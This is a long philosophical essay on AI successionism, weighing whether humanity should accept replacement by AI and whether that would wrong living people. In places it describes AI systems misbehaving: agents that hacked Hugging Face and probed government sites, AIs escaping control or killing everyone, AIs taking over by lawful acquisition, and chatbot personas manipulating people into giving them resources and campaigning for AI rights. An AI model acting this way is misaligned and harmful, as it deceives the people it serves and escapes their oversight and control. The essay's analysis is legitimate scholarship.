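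Stopping is better for a company when q, the chance it gives the other company of stopping, is above one half. If each company puts that chance at 60%, both stop. If each puts it at 40%, both continue, as each thought likely. The two cases involve the same technology and values, and differ only in what the companies expect of each other.

This works only if each company prefers a joint halt to winning alone. If continuing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the value of continuing would be 1 + 3q, which is always higher than 3q. Both companies would then continue whatever each expected the other to do, and only an outside authority or an enforceable agreement could stop them. People who say the race is inevitable often assume that the companies prefer winning alone, while those who call for a mutual pause hope that they prefer a joint halt.

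### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 are a partial test of whether replacement is inevitable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The company said it would resume only when confident it had further safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

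These pauses are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can stop AI development, since leading companies did stop, at least briefly, even with rivals close behind. But both companies stopped to make their systems safer, and neither gave up on building more powerful AI. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within a week of restarting its largest run. The pauses are therefore only weak evidence that anyone could stop development for decades.

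On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of development, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Companies would behave this way if each were willing to hold back as long as the others did, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

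Anthropic had moved the other way in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that expected its rivals to continue would make the same choice in the example, even if it preferred that everyone stop.

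Politicians have been less willing to slow down. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) describes the American president's refusal, and he had said a few days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His position makes a long pause much less likely while he is in office. But he or a successor could reverse this policy, and his government had just agreed to hold talks with China about superintelligence. Resistance could be shown to be futile only if the main governments agreed on a limit, inspected each other's data centres and still failed to enforce it, which they have not yet tried to do.

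## Would any successor do?

As long as people can influence which AIs get built, a successionist has to decide whether it matters which one takes over. Accepting replacement unconditionally implies that it doesn't, but Daniel Faggella, who has probably done more than anyone to promote the idea of an AI successor, thinks it matters enormously.

### Faggella's worthy successor

In his essays, Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He told the Wall Street Journal that he doesn't believe humans can be the "eternal locus of all moral value and volition", a remark that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes.

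Faggella requires a successor to be conscious and autopoietic. Biologists call a living thing autopoietic if it can produce and maintain itself. Faggella uses the word more broadly, for something that can keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) discussed with him the two traits, whether a successor's sentience matters, and which kinds of succession we should avoid.

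Faggella bases both traits on an idea he calls "potentia", a word he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who thought that everything strives to go on existing. A creature's potentia is the set of powers that help it do so. A bacterium can swim towards food, a bird can fly, and people can reason, cooperate and build machines. Over billions of years life has gained more of these powers, and with them came things like friendship and music, which no worm could have imagined. Faggella expects that minds beyond ours could have goods that we can't imagine. He wants this expansion to continue, but he doesn't think any particular species has to continue it.

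The same theory makes Faggella doubt that even a worthy successor would keep humans for long. A mind that kept gaining new powers would also keep finding new things to value, so any initial concern for humans would probably not last. He mocks the hope that people will stay in charge forever as an "eternal hominid kingdom". He would like the successor to treat us well, but he doesn't count on it.

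This creates a problem for Faggella's own test of worthiness. If nobody can predict how a mind's values will change, checking them before the handover reveals little about what it will value a thousand years later. The mind might even lose its consciousness while redesigning itself to be more efficient. Faggella could reply that human values may also change beyond recognition, but that would only show that both futures are uncertain.

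He doesn't want companies to rush, because he thinks a race between companies or countries would produce whichever AI was most useful for winning, and that it would be worthy only by luck. He therefore wants international coordination first, so that people can work out what kind of successor they want and how to get it. The podcast London Futurists describes a three-by-three matrix he uses to classify political positions on AI by the future people want and the methods they would use to reach it. Someone can share his hopes for a posthuman future and still want strict controls on who builds it.

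### The trouble with a single measure

The critic who told the parable of the plastic forest thinks that Faggella, like many technologists, mistakenly looks for one scientific quantity that explains all value. Complexity is a popular choice. A standard measure of it is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given piece of data. A short program can print "AB" a million times, but a program that prints a random string usually has to contain the whole string, so the most complex possible universe by this measure would be random noise.

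Other measures do no better. Entropy is highest when matter has dispersed into a cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is highest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. The critic suspects that intelligence seems more promising only because nobody can define it mathematically. If we had a definition, we would probably find its maximum just as absurd.

The critic accuses Faggella of avoiding the problem by inventing a word, and cites his essay on AI romantic partners as a sign of what potentia leaves out. Faggella recommends virtual lovers that act as "muses", using a man's wish to earn a woman's love to make him focus and work harder. A theory that treats love mainly as a source of productivity is a doubtful guide to the future of the universe. But the essay is about how men should use a technology, and Faggella could value love for other reasons too.

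One reader defends Faggella by interpreting potentia as a process in which life becomes more complex and the individuals who take part are respected, rather than as a quantity to be maximised without limit. The question then becomes what sort of process should shape the future, such as how decentralised it should be and how open to new ideas. This reader doesn't assume that AIs must take humanity's place.

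This interpretation avoids the cloud of gas, but we still need a standard for telling a good process from a bad one, because new powers also keep appearing in an arms race. Respect for individuals is a reasonable standard, but it is hard to reconcile with Faggella's expectation that a worthy successor would soon stop looking after us.

Another reader points out that a successionist doesn't need a formula. Someone might spend years with a compassionate, poetic AI and decide to leave the world to it instead of having children. That would be an ordinary judgement about an individual, like choosing an heir, and it would be a good one only if the AI really had the qualities it seemed to have.

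### A successor that feels nothing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody was conscious, which he called a "Disneyland without children". This could happen without anyone wanting it. If unconscious systems did most jobs more cheaply than conscious ones, competition could gradually eliminate every mind able to enjoy the results.

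Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, believes that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. He appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Even if conscious machines had the same moral status as humans, we would not be obliged to step aside for them. But the condition in the title is important, because an unconditional successionist would want us to step aside even for machines that weren't conscious.

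Experts disagree widely about when, or whether, machines will meet this condition. In a 2025 survey of 582 AI researchers by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola, David Chalmers and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds and related fields the same year. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and about a 50% chance that one will have been created by 2050. People who study digital minds may be more inclined than others to think them possible.

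The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a computer that only processes information would never have it. The philosopher Tom McClelland is agnostic and thinks we may have no reliable way to find out whether a computer is conscious. Derek Shiller, who wrote the defence of human replacement, helped build a statistical model that combines evidence from many competing theories of consciousness. In 2026 he and his colleagues reported that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively.

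Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that AI successors might not be conscious, because consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves and today's AIs have nothing like them. It is unclear whether an artificial mind would need them to be conscious. We can't find out whether an AI is conscious by asking it, because a language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings and could describe them whether or not it had any.

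A 90% chance that machine consciousness is possible in principle is also weak evidence that a particular machine is conscious. The first AI able to take over might not be conscious.

The essay *Not the end of all value* rejects the idea that a future run by soulless machines would be worthless. It argues that even in the worst futures the stars would still shine, and that existence is itself a gift. This may be comforting, but the stars would shine whether or not anyone built a successor.

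### A successor with worthless aims

Consciousness would not be enough if the successor spent its existence on something pointless. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future without detailed guidance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. His best example is boredom. An AI with nearly all our values but not our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Omitting one value could thus remove nearly all of the future's worth.

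The example shows that value can be fragile, but not that every omission does as much harm. People differ in how much they care about music or sport, and lives without either can still be good. Evolution also produced curiosity and affection in some very different animals, so these traits may not be as rare among possible minds as Yudkowsky fears.

Alexander notes that some valuable activities would follow from almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it build better paperclip machines. But it would have no such reason to make music. He also worries that many copies of one AI working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

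*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people underrate unaligned AIs because they picture a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser. Real AIs might have more ordinary aims. They might also be more conscious than humans, so someone who is only 70% sure that they would be conscious at all still can't assume that their lives would be worth less than ours on average. The essay concludes that if the only aim is to maximise total welfare, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and could plausibly be zero.

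This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain that an unaligned AI would be worthless. But uncertainty is a reason to investigate before choosing. Suppose an aligned AI would produce a future worth 1, and an unaligned one is equally likely to produce a future worth 0 or 2. Both options are worth 1 on average. If we could first find out which kind of unaligned AI we had, we would release it when it was worth 2 and choose the aligned AI otherwise. The average would rise to

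0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

So even someone who thinks the two options are equally good on average should be willing to pay a lot to learn more.

The example also leaves out futures worse than an empty universe. Pain may be one of the simplest ways to make a creature avoid damage, which would explain why so many animals feel it. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering might therefore build huge numbers of worker minds that could feel pain, if that made them work better.

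### Christiano's middle case

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would still be morally valuable. In his view, some unaligned AIs would be acceptable successors, but not all.

He defined a good successor as an AI he would rather give control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth at least nine-tenths as much as an aligned AI.

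Christiano distinguished whether an AI deserves our concern from whether its goals are good. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still want to do something worthless with the galaxy. He thought people were too quick to compare AIs to children, and offered a corporation as an equally realistic comparison. Optimists imagine our automated children spreading through space and making strange art, but we could just as well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximising some strange version of profit.

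He also expected that companies would learn to design AIs that attract sympathy, perhaps by seeming more human than humans. If we trusted whichever AI moved us most, we could hand the universe to the automated PepsiCo, and anyone who objected would look like a monster. Someone who wants to leave the world to a poetic AI companion runs the same risk.

Christiano nevertheless thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and supported this with a thought experiment he admitted was insane. Suppose programmers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation much like ours, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose its own planet and gain someone else's. They would all be better off exchanging planets than accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

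A selfish civilisation could cheat by accepting another planet while keeping its own. To prevent this, the programmers would first test the simulated people and release them only if they would do the same for others. Christiano added that we can't be sure we aren't simulated people taking this test, which gives even selfish people a reason to be generous.

Some readers objected that predicting how a simulated civilisation would behave once it was free might be as hard as aligning an AI in the first place. Others said that if we would welcome these people because they care about roughly what we care about, then they *are* aligned with us. Christiano was using "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that tries to do what its operators want, so this second objection doesn't refute his claim. But the example only supports accepting successors that closely resemble us, not an AI that a company trained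 to make money.

He tentatively guessed that if we failed to align AI, choosing a good unaligned one might recover 25% of the value we would otherwise lose. He thought further work could change this figure to zero or to more than 90%. Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably good, he would prefer an aligned one, because it would give us more time to think before we did anything irreversible. A good successor was his "Plan B", and he thought the question of which AIs would qualify was badly neglected.

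Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a more favourable view of handing over to AIs that pursue the good. It argues that the future will probably fall far short of what it could be anyway, so the AIs only have to do better than that, and that human values will change greatly over long periods whoever is in charge. As a compromise, present values could govern nearby space, while AIs used distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

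This compromise would give humans much more security than Faggella's plan. However, the whole case concerns AIs that really pursue the good, so it doesn't support releasing an AI before we know whether it does.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that AI successors could serve as insurance, though they don't think replacing humanity would be ideal. According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a published reply to their paper, they want successors ready to carry on much of what is valuable about human life in case a catastrophe such as runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic destroys us. Even Nina Panickssery, who rejects successionism, accepts in *why i am not a successionist* that a worthy successor would be worth attempting if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

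According to the reply, the money and effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, but nobody can be certain of preventing it, so ignoring the worst case could be irresponsible.

The problem is harder if the catastrophe is AI itself. A rogue superintelligence might stop the successors from being built, perhaps because it wanted their computers. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist it. The reply points out that if we had friendly AIs strong enough to do that, we would expect them to be able to save humanity too.

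Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. According to the reply, this is unlikely, since in the usual scenarios such a system is a powerful tool that feels nothing and pursues a goal in a way its makers didn't foresee. For example, an AI asked to find a cure for cancer might give everyone cancer to speed up the research. A company that designs a machine only to be useful has no particular reason to give it the qualities that would make its existence valuable. This is a strong objection to unconditional acceptance, because the AI most likely to escape a company's control would be one the company had built as a tool.

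Lavazza and Vilaça think successors could be valuable even without consciousness. Such successors might share our memories, beliefs and desires closely enough to count as continuations of us, and perhaps they could still gain knowledge or finish our projects. The reply tests this view with a thought experiment in which we are offered extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker. We might write a great novel or become brilliant at chess, but we would never be aware of it, and no conscious person would ever read the book. Few of us would want those years. According to the reply, Lavazza and Vilaça have a much better case for conscious successors, so their insurance policy depends on learning how to create consciousness and how to test for it.

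### How long is it worth waiting?

All this investigation would take time, and the delay may seem a terrible loss to someone who cares about cosmic value. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that if people could live around all the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies, we would lose about a hundred trillion potential lives for each second we delayed settling them. Yet he concluded that even someone who wanted to maximise the number of happy lives should put safety before speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years.

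Suppose the future will last a billion years, its value builds up evenly, and only a good successor would make it worth anything. A delay of 10 million years costs 1% of that future. If the chance of a good successor is 50% now and would be 51% after the delay, the two options are worth

release now: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

wait: 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.5049.

Waiting is slightly better. The extra percentage point would justify a delay of up to 19.6 million years. A fifty-year delay would need to raise the chance of a good successor by only one part in 40 million.

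This calculation doesn't depend on whether the future minds are human. A successionist who hopes for a flourishing machine civilisation loses just as much if an unconscious corporation takes over instead. So people who care about cosmic value have a strong reason to oppose releasing AI without regard to what kind of successor it would be, even if they would be content for humans to disappear.

Small improvements in a surviving civilisation can also matter more than improvements in its chance of surviving. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the probability that we avoid a nearly worthless future from the quality of the future if we do. If the probability is 80% and the quality is 10% of the best we could achieve, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Raising the probability by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected value, while raising the quality by one percentage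 point adds 0.8, eight times as much. A successionist with these estimates should care more about what the successor would do with the universe than about ensuring that a successor exists.

### The best case for speed

Accelerationists can answer that civilisation may not survive the wait. The calculation counted only the time lost, but nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end the chance of any successor. Suppose each year carries a 0.1% risk of this. The chance of getting through twenty years is then about 98%, and

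0.51 × 0.98 ≈ 0.50.

The extra percentage point now justifies a delay of just under 20 years, instead of nearly 20 million. This is the strongest objection to applying Bostrom's calculation to long pauses.

How much it matters depends on the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that were the only danger, the same percentage point would justify waiting nearly 20,000 years. Wars and engineered diseases are more likely, but they might leave survivors who could rebuild and try again. A worthless successor might also be worse than none. If other intelligent life could arise in our part of the universe, a worthless AI that spread through the galaxies might take the space that life would have used, which would stay free if humanity died out on Earth.

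Another danger is that a pause might become permanent, either because the public grew used to it or because a government that gained the power to enforce it became a lasting tyranny. If waiting would raise the chance of a good successor from 50% to 51%, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of permanent stagnation was below about 2%. If it would raise the chance to 80%, it would be worthwhile at any risk below 37.5%. A short pause with a clear purpose is therefore easier to defend than an indefinite ban.

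Accelerationists can also say that researchers learn how to make AI safe by building it, so they might learn very little during a complete halt. If only the careful developers stopped, the careless ones could take the lead, which might lower the chance of a good successor. These objections are serious against some kinds of delay, but weaker against a coordinated slowdown in which researchers keep studying existing systems.

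But these arguments all depend on the odds of a good outcome, so relying on them is a form of conditional acceptance. An accelerationist who does so should want to slow down if it turned out that other catastrophes were unlikely or that a few years of research would help a great deal.

Bostrom has since given a different argument for speed in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die of ageing or disease unless medicine improves dramatically, so he thinks it could be in their interest to accept a considerable risk. Successionists can't use this argument to defend releasing an AI regardless of what it does to people, because it justifies the risk by the chance of saving those people's lives.

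## Would replacement wrong the people replaced?

Replacing humanity could be wrong even if the successor were certain to be conscious, wise and happy, and would do far more good with the universe than we would. A burglar who gives the stolen money to a good cause has still wronged the owner, and people might likewise have no right to bring about a better world by getting rid of existing people.

### Going extinct and being extinct

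In the 2025 paper on misaligned superintelligence, Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from being extinct, the situation afterwards. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Torres sorts views into three families by what they add to this:

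- **Equivalence views** add nothing. Extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens.
- **Further-loss views** hold that being extinct is also bad, even if nobody suffered on the way.
- **Pro-extinctionist views** hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

Torres illustrates the three families of views with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. All three normally agree that the catastrophe gets worse with every death. When the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks it stops getting worse, a further-loss theorist thinks it suddenly becomes much worse, and a pro-extinctionist thinks things improve.

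Equivalence theorists, who include Torres with some qualifications, would consider an AI that killed everyone the worst catastrophe possible, since no other could kill so many. They would also count as a harm the despair of people who knew that nobody would be left. But they would have no objection if the AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children. They disagree among themselves about an AI that killed everyone instantly and without warning. Followers of Epicurus think death can't harm the person who dies, so they would struggle to say what was bad about it. Others would say it deprived 8 billion people of the rest of their lives.

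Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing too. The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, but he accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, not a "killing-extinction". Shiller also rules out force. Torres mentions a few exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which wanted to exterminate humanity for the sake of the planet. So someone can be sure that a world of machines would be better and still consistently think it monstrous to kill people to bring it about.

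Further-loss theorists would condemn the killing as well, but they disagree about what else would be lost, partly because they define humanity differently. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. By these definitions, an AI that murdered all 8 billion of us and took our place might not have caused human extinction.

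### What would be lost besides lives?

The deaths alone can't explain why extinction seems so terrible. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference is that other people will outlive them.

Derek Parfit made the best-known argument about this difference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill another 80 million. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because 80 million survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last for millions of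 years. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a steady population. That is about 63,000 times the number of people the first war would kill.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him: utilitarians, who care about all the happiness that would be lost, and people who care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and who think the greatest achievements are still to come. AI successors could replace both losses if they were happy, and they might be better scientists than we are. Progress towards justice is harder to replace, since a civilisation that began by killing its makers would have started with a terrible injustice, but a peaceful succession would avoid that problem. Parfit's argument therefore gives us strong reason to fear an empty universe or a worthless successor, but only weak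 reason to fear a good one.

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, is more concerned with what the survival of others means to people now. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine learning that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He predicts that most of us would feel "profound dismay", and that hardly anyone would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. He also thinks few of us would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by adding up the joys and miseries it would end.

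Some of this dismay would be for loved ones who would die violently. Scheffler therefore also discusses a version, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile and nobody is killed. He still expects "apathy, anomie, and despair", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*. Many of our projects depend on people who will live after us. A cure for cancer, for example, may be decades away, and its value lies mostly in the patients it would save over a long time. Scheffler thinks researchers might lose interest in their work without these future patients, and that campaigners and people who build institutions might lose interest in theirs.

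Whether AIs could make up for this depends on the project. A physicist who wants someone to complete her theory might be content for an AI to do it. That could not console a cancer researcher, because machines don't get cancer. People who keep a language or a religious festival alive usually want other people to speak it or celebrate it, so a perfect record in a machine's memory would not be enough.

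This loss would affect living people and could begin years before any replacement, as soon as they believed it was coming. Equivalence theorists can therefore count it too. But Scheffler admits he is guessing how people would react. Someone like Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as his descendants, might feel no dismay.

The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity rather than to maximise the number of happy lives. If only the number mattered, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived all at once and then died out, or lived one generation after another for millions of years. Frick thinks we can cherish something without wanting more of it. He also wants humanity to flourish, and does not think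 we have the same reason to keep it going in misery.

Frick thinks humanity is special because of traits such as language, rational thought, art, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history. An AI civilisation could have all of these and so be valuable for its own sake too. But that would not entitle anyone to destroy humanity to make room for it. Similarly, a government that values the Great Sphinx of Giza for its own sake will not demolish it to build a finer one.

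Frick also imagines generations of humans who don't know that earlier generations existed. He thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost in that case, although the species would survive. AIs that had learned from our books would know far more about our past than those people would, so some of what he values could continue in them.

In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns resists this conclusion. She agrees that humanity is more than a collection of human bodies. If a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, she would say that humanity had ended even though the species had not. But she thinks human bodies are necessary too, so humanity would also end if conscious machines replaced us and did everything we can do. Following Bernard Williams, she argues that it matters to us that humans are the ones doing these things. This explains why people would have something to mourn, but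 it would not persuade anyone who doesn't share that attachment to humans.

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen made the most direct case against swapping humanity for something better, although he wasn't writing about AI. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. One reason is that we can value something as the particular thing it is. Another is that we can have a special relation to it, as a widow has to her wedding ring. Cohen also suggests that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

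Even if an AI civilisation were better than ours, Cohen would deny that this alone justified replacing ours. But the review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that his bias towards existing value is not absolute, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it. The bias also doesn't count against new minds that live alongside us.

Other philosophers accept many of Cohen's judgements but doubt his explanation. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that most of his examples do not favour his theory over standard theories of value. Someone who prefers an old cathedral to a more beautiful new one may simply think the old one's history makes it more valuable. If so, a successionist who claims that machines would produce a better world must also count the value of humanity's history. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Quigley bases the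 reason to preserve things on our attachments to them, which are painful to break. This gives people today a strong reason to preserve humanity, but that reason would weaken if they stopped caring about it.

### What could living people object to?

People have a right not to be killed, and most of us think a large benefit to others does not normally override it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five people who would die without transplants. The case for killing people to make room for machines is weaker still, because the machines, unlike the five patients, do not exist yet.

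Contractualism, developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, explains why numbers don't settle such cases. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one person's very serious one.

In 2017 Finneron-Burns used this theory to examine four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She concluded that only the last two count, because nobody can object on behalf of people who will never exist or on behalf of civilisation itself. Everyone alive could therefore reject a principle that allowed an AI to kill them. The prospect of a trillion happy machines would not change this,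 because machines that don't yet exist cannot reject a principle that protects living people.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that this kind of contractualism can give weight to merely possible people. If they are right, our possible grandchildren might have a complaint about extinction. But possible machines might also have a complaint about not being built, and they would have more to lose if their lives would be better than our grandchildren's. Defenders of humanity therefore gain little from counting possible humans unless they can show that possible machines don't count.

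The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects to the way replacement would probably come about. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to rely on force or trickery, and neither would make the result legitimate. He cites no poll, but his claim about what people want is very plausible. He also thinks people today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later, or to betray the ancestors who struggled and sacrificed to get us here.

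The argument about force and trickery is the strongest of these arguments, because it depends only on what is owed to living people. The argument about later people faces the same difficulty as Beard and Kaczmarek's reply. Our ancestors' wishes matter less than Kulveit suggests, since many of our ancestors also wanted us to keep their kings and religions, and few of us think we wronged them by refusing.

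### Three ways to be replaced

Replacement could also happen without force or trickery. AIs might acquire everything through lawful trade, or people might freely choose AIs as their heirs. The table compares these routes with killing, on the assumption that the AIs are conscious and happy in every case.

| Objection | AIs kill everyone | AIs acquire everything lawfully | People choose AI heirs over children |
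|---|---|---|---|
| It violates people's right to life | Yes | No | No |
| Living people did not agree to it | Yes | They agreed to each sale, but perhaps not to the result | No |
| It makes people's projects pointless | Yes, if they know it is coming | For many people | Only if they still want human successors |
| Something valuable for its own sake ends | Yes | Only if people also die out | Yes |
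| An existing good gives way to a better one | Yes | In part, as people lose their place | Yes |

In the second hypothetical case, AIs run better companies than people do, save their profits and gradually buy most of the land, factories and media. Voters also elect them to more and more offices because they do the work well. Nobody is robbed or cheated, but after a century people own little and have no say in how society is run.

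A successionist might say that nobody can complain, because each step was voluntary. But people can agree to every step and still end up with a result that they would all reject. Suppose that each of 1,000 landowners in a town can sell to an AI company for £10,000 more than her land is worth to her. Each sale makes the town slightly worse for people to live in, which costs every landowner £20. A landowner who sells gains £9,980 whatever the others do, so they all sell. Each has then gained £10,000 and lost

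1,000 × £20 = £20,000,

so they are all £10,000 worse off than if nobody had sold.

These figures are invented, and the sales would be harmless if the company paid enough to cover the whole loss. But the example shows that people can consent to individual sales without consenting to their combined effect. They could reasonably reject a rule that allowed unlimited sales, and vote for a limit. Some sales might not be very voluntary either. If machines had driven wages below the cost of food, a family that sold its house to eat would have had little choice. Children born after the sales would not have agreed to them.

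In this second case, humans might survive as a comfortable minority, so Frick's worry about the end of humanity might not apply. But they would still have lost the power to govern themselves, which many people value even when someone else could govern them better.

In the third case, everyone who wants a child is free to have one, and nobody pressures them. People come to prefer raising AIs, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the last humans die peacefully in old age. Equivalence theorists have no objection to this, and it isn't wrong under contractualism as Finneron-Burns applies it, because no living person has a complaint. The dismay Scheffler describes would also mostly disappear, since people who choose AI heirs presumably expect them to carry on what they care about.

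Quigley's reason to preserve humanity would disappear too if people were no longer attached to its future. Toby Handfield similarly thinks that the most important reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening our end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between those reasons and their own attachments. People who had happily chosen AI heirs would not face that conflict, because they would no longer have those attachments.

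Frick's and Cohen's objections apply even if people willingly let humanity go, because humanity is valuable and would still be gone. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Jacob Nebel favours an "object-affecting" version of Cohen's view, which, as its name suggests, concerns how a choice affects the valuable thing itself. That version could support an objection even when nobody cared about the thing any more.

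But it is hard to say whom this would wrong. When the last speakers of a language decide to raise their children in another one, the world loses something irreplaceable, and linguists are right to regret it. Still, the parents have wronged nobody, and forcing them to keep the language alive would be worse. Similarly, Frick's and Cohen's arguments give people in the third case a reason to hope that some of them will have children, but hardly a reason to make them.

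The third case is also much less likely than it sounds. Torres reports estimates that a species like ours needs between 150 and 40,000 members to survive. Even the highest figure is only one in 200,000 of the 8 billion people alive. If slightly more than that wanted children and could find partners, and enough of their descendants felt the same way, humanity would continue. A completely free choice would therefore probably leave some humans alive, and if none were left, we should suspect that someone had interfered.

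The interference might be subtle. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He says some personas of ChatGPT-4o, an older and fairly simple model, already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. A more capable AI could be far more persuasive without having better arguments. If it got people to prefer AI heirs by exploiting their loneliness, their seemingly free choice would be closer to the result of trickery.

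Kulveit leaves open a future handover. He thinks individuals and societies could become much wiser, and that a wiser humanity might decide, after careful thought, to hand over control. People would have to keep control until then to be able to make that decision.

### Has any generation agreed to its successors?

A successionist can reply that this demand for consent is unreasonable because no generation has ever met it. Nobody asked the people of 1900 whether they approved of those who would run the world in 2000, and many would have said no. The young didn't need permission to be born, to grow up with different values or to take over when the old died. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Sutton's related point that we guide and teach our children but "ultimately, they grow into their own beings".

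This is a good reply to anyone who wants a veto over future values. If we have no right to approve our great-grandchildren's religion or politics, it is hard to see why we would have a right to approve everything AIs come to believe.

Earlier generations never had to agree to being replaced, but that does not justify killing people to make way for AI. The people of 1900 died of old age, illness and war, and their grandchildren did not kill them to take their place. While they lived, they kept their property and any vote they had. Ordinary succession also involves consent, since millions of families choose to have children, whereas a few companies could create AI successors for everyone.

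The reply helps a successionist more in the second case, where nobody dies and the old order loses its power lawfully, much as landed aristocrats lost theirs to manufacturers. The aristocrats had no right to keep that power, but they became citizens with the same rights as everyone else, and their children could become manufacturers. People who lost their power to superintelligences might never be able to compete for it again, so they would have good reason to insist on guarantees before the change began.

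## Why does the view spread, and does it affect AI companies?

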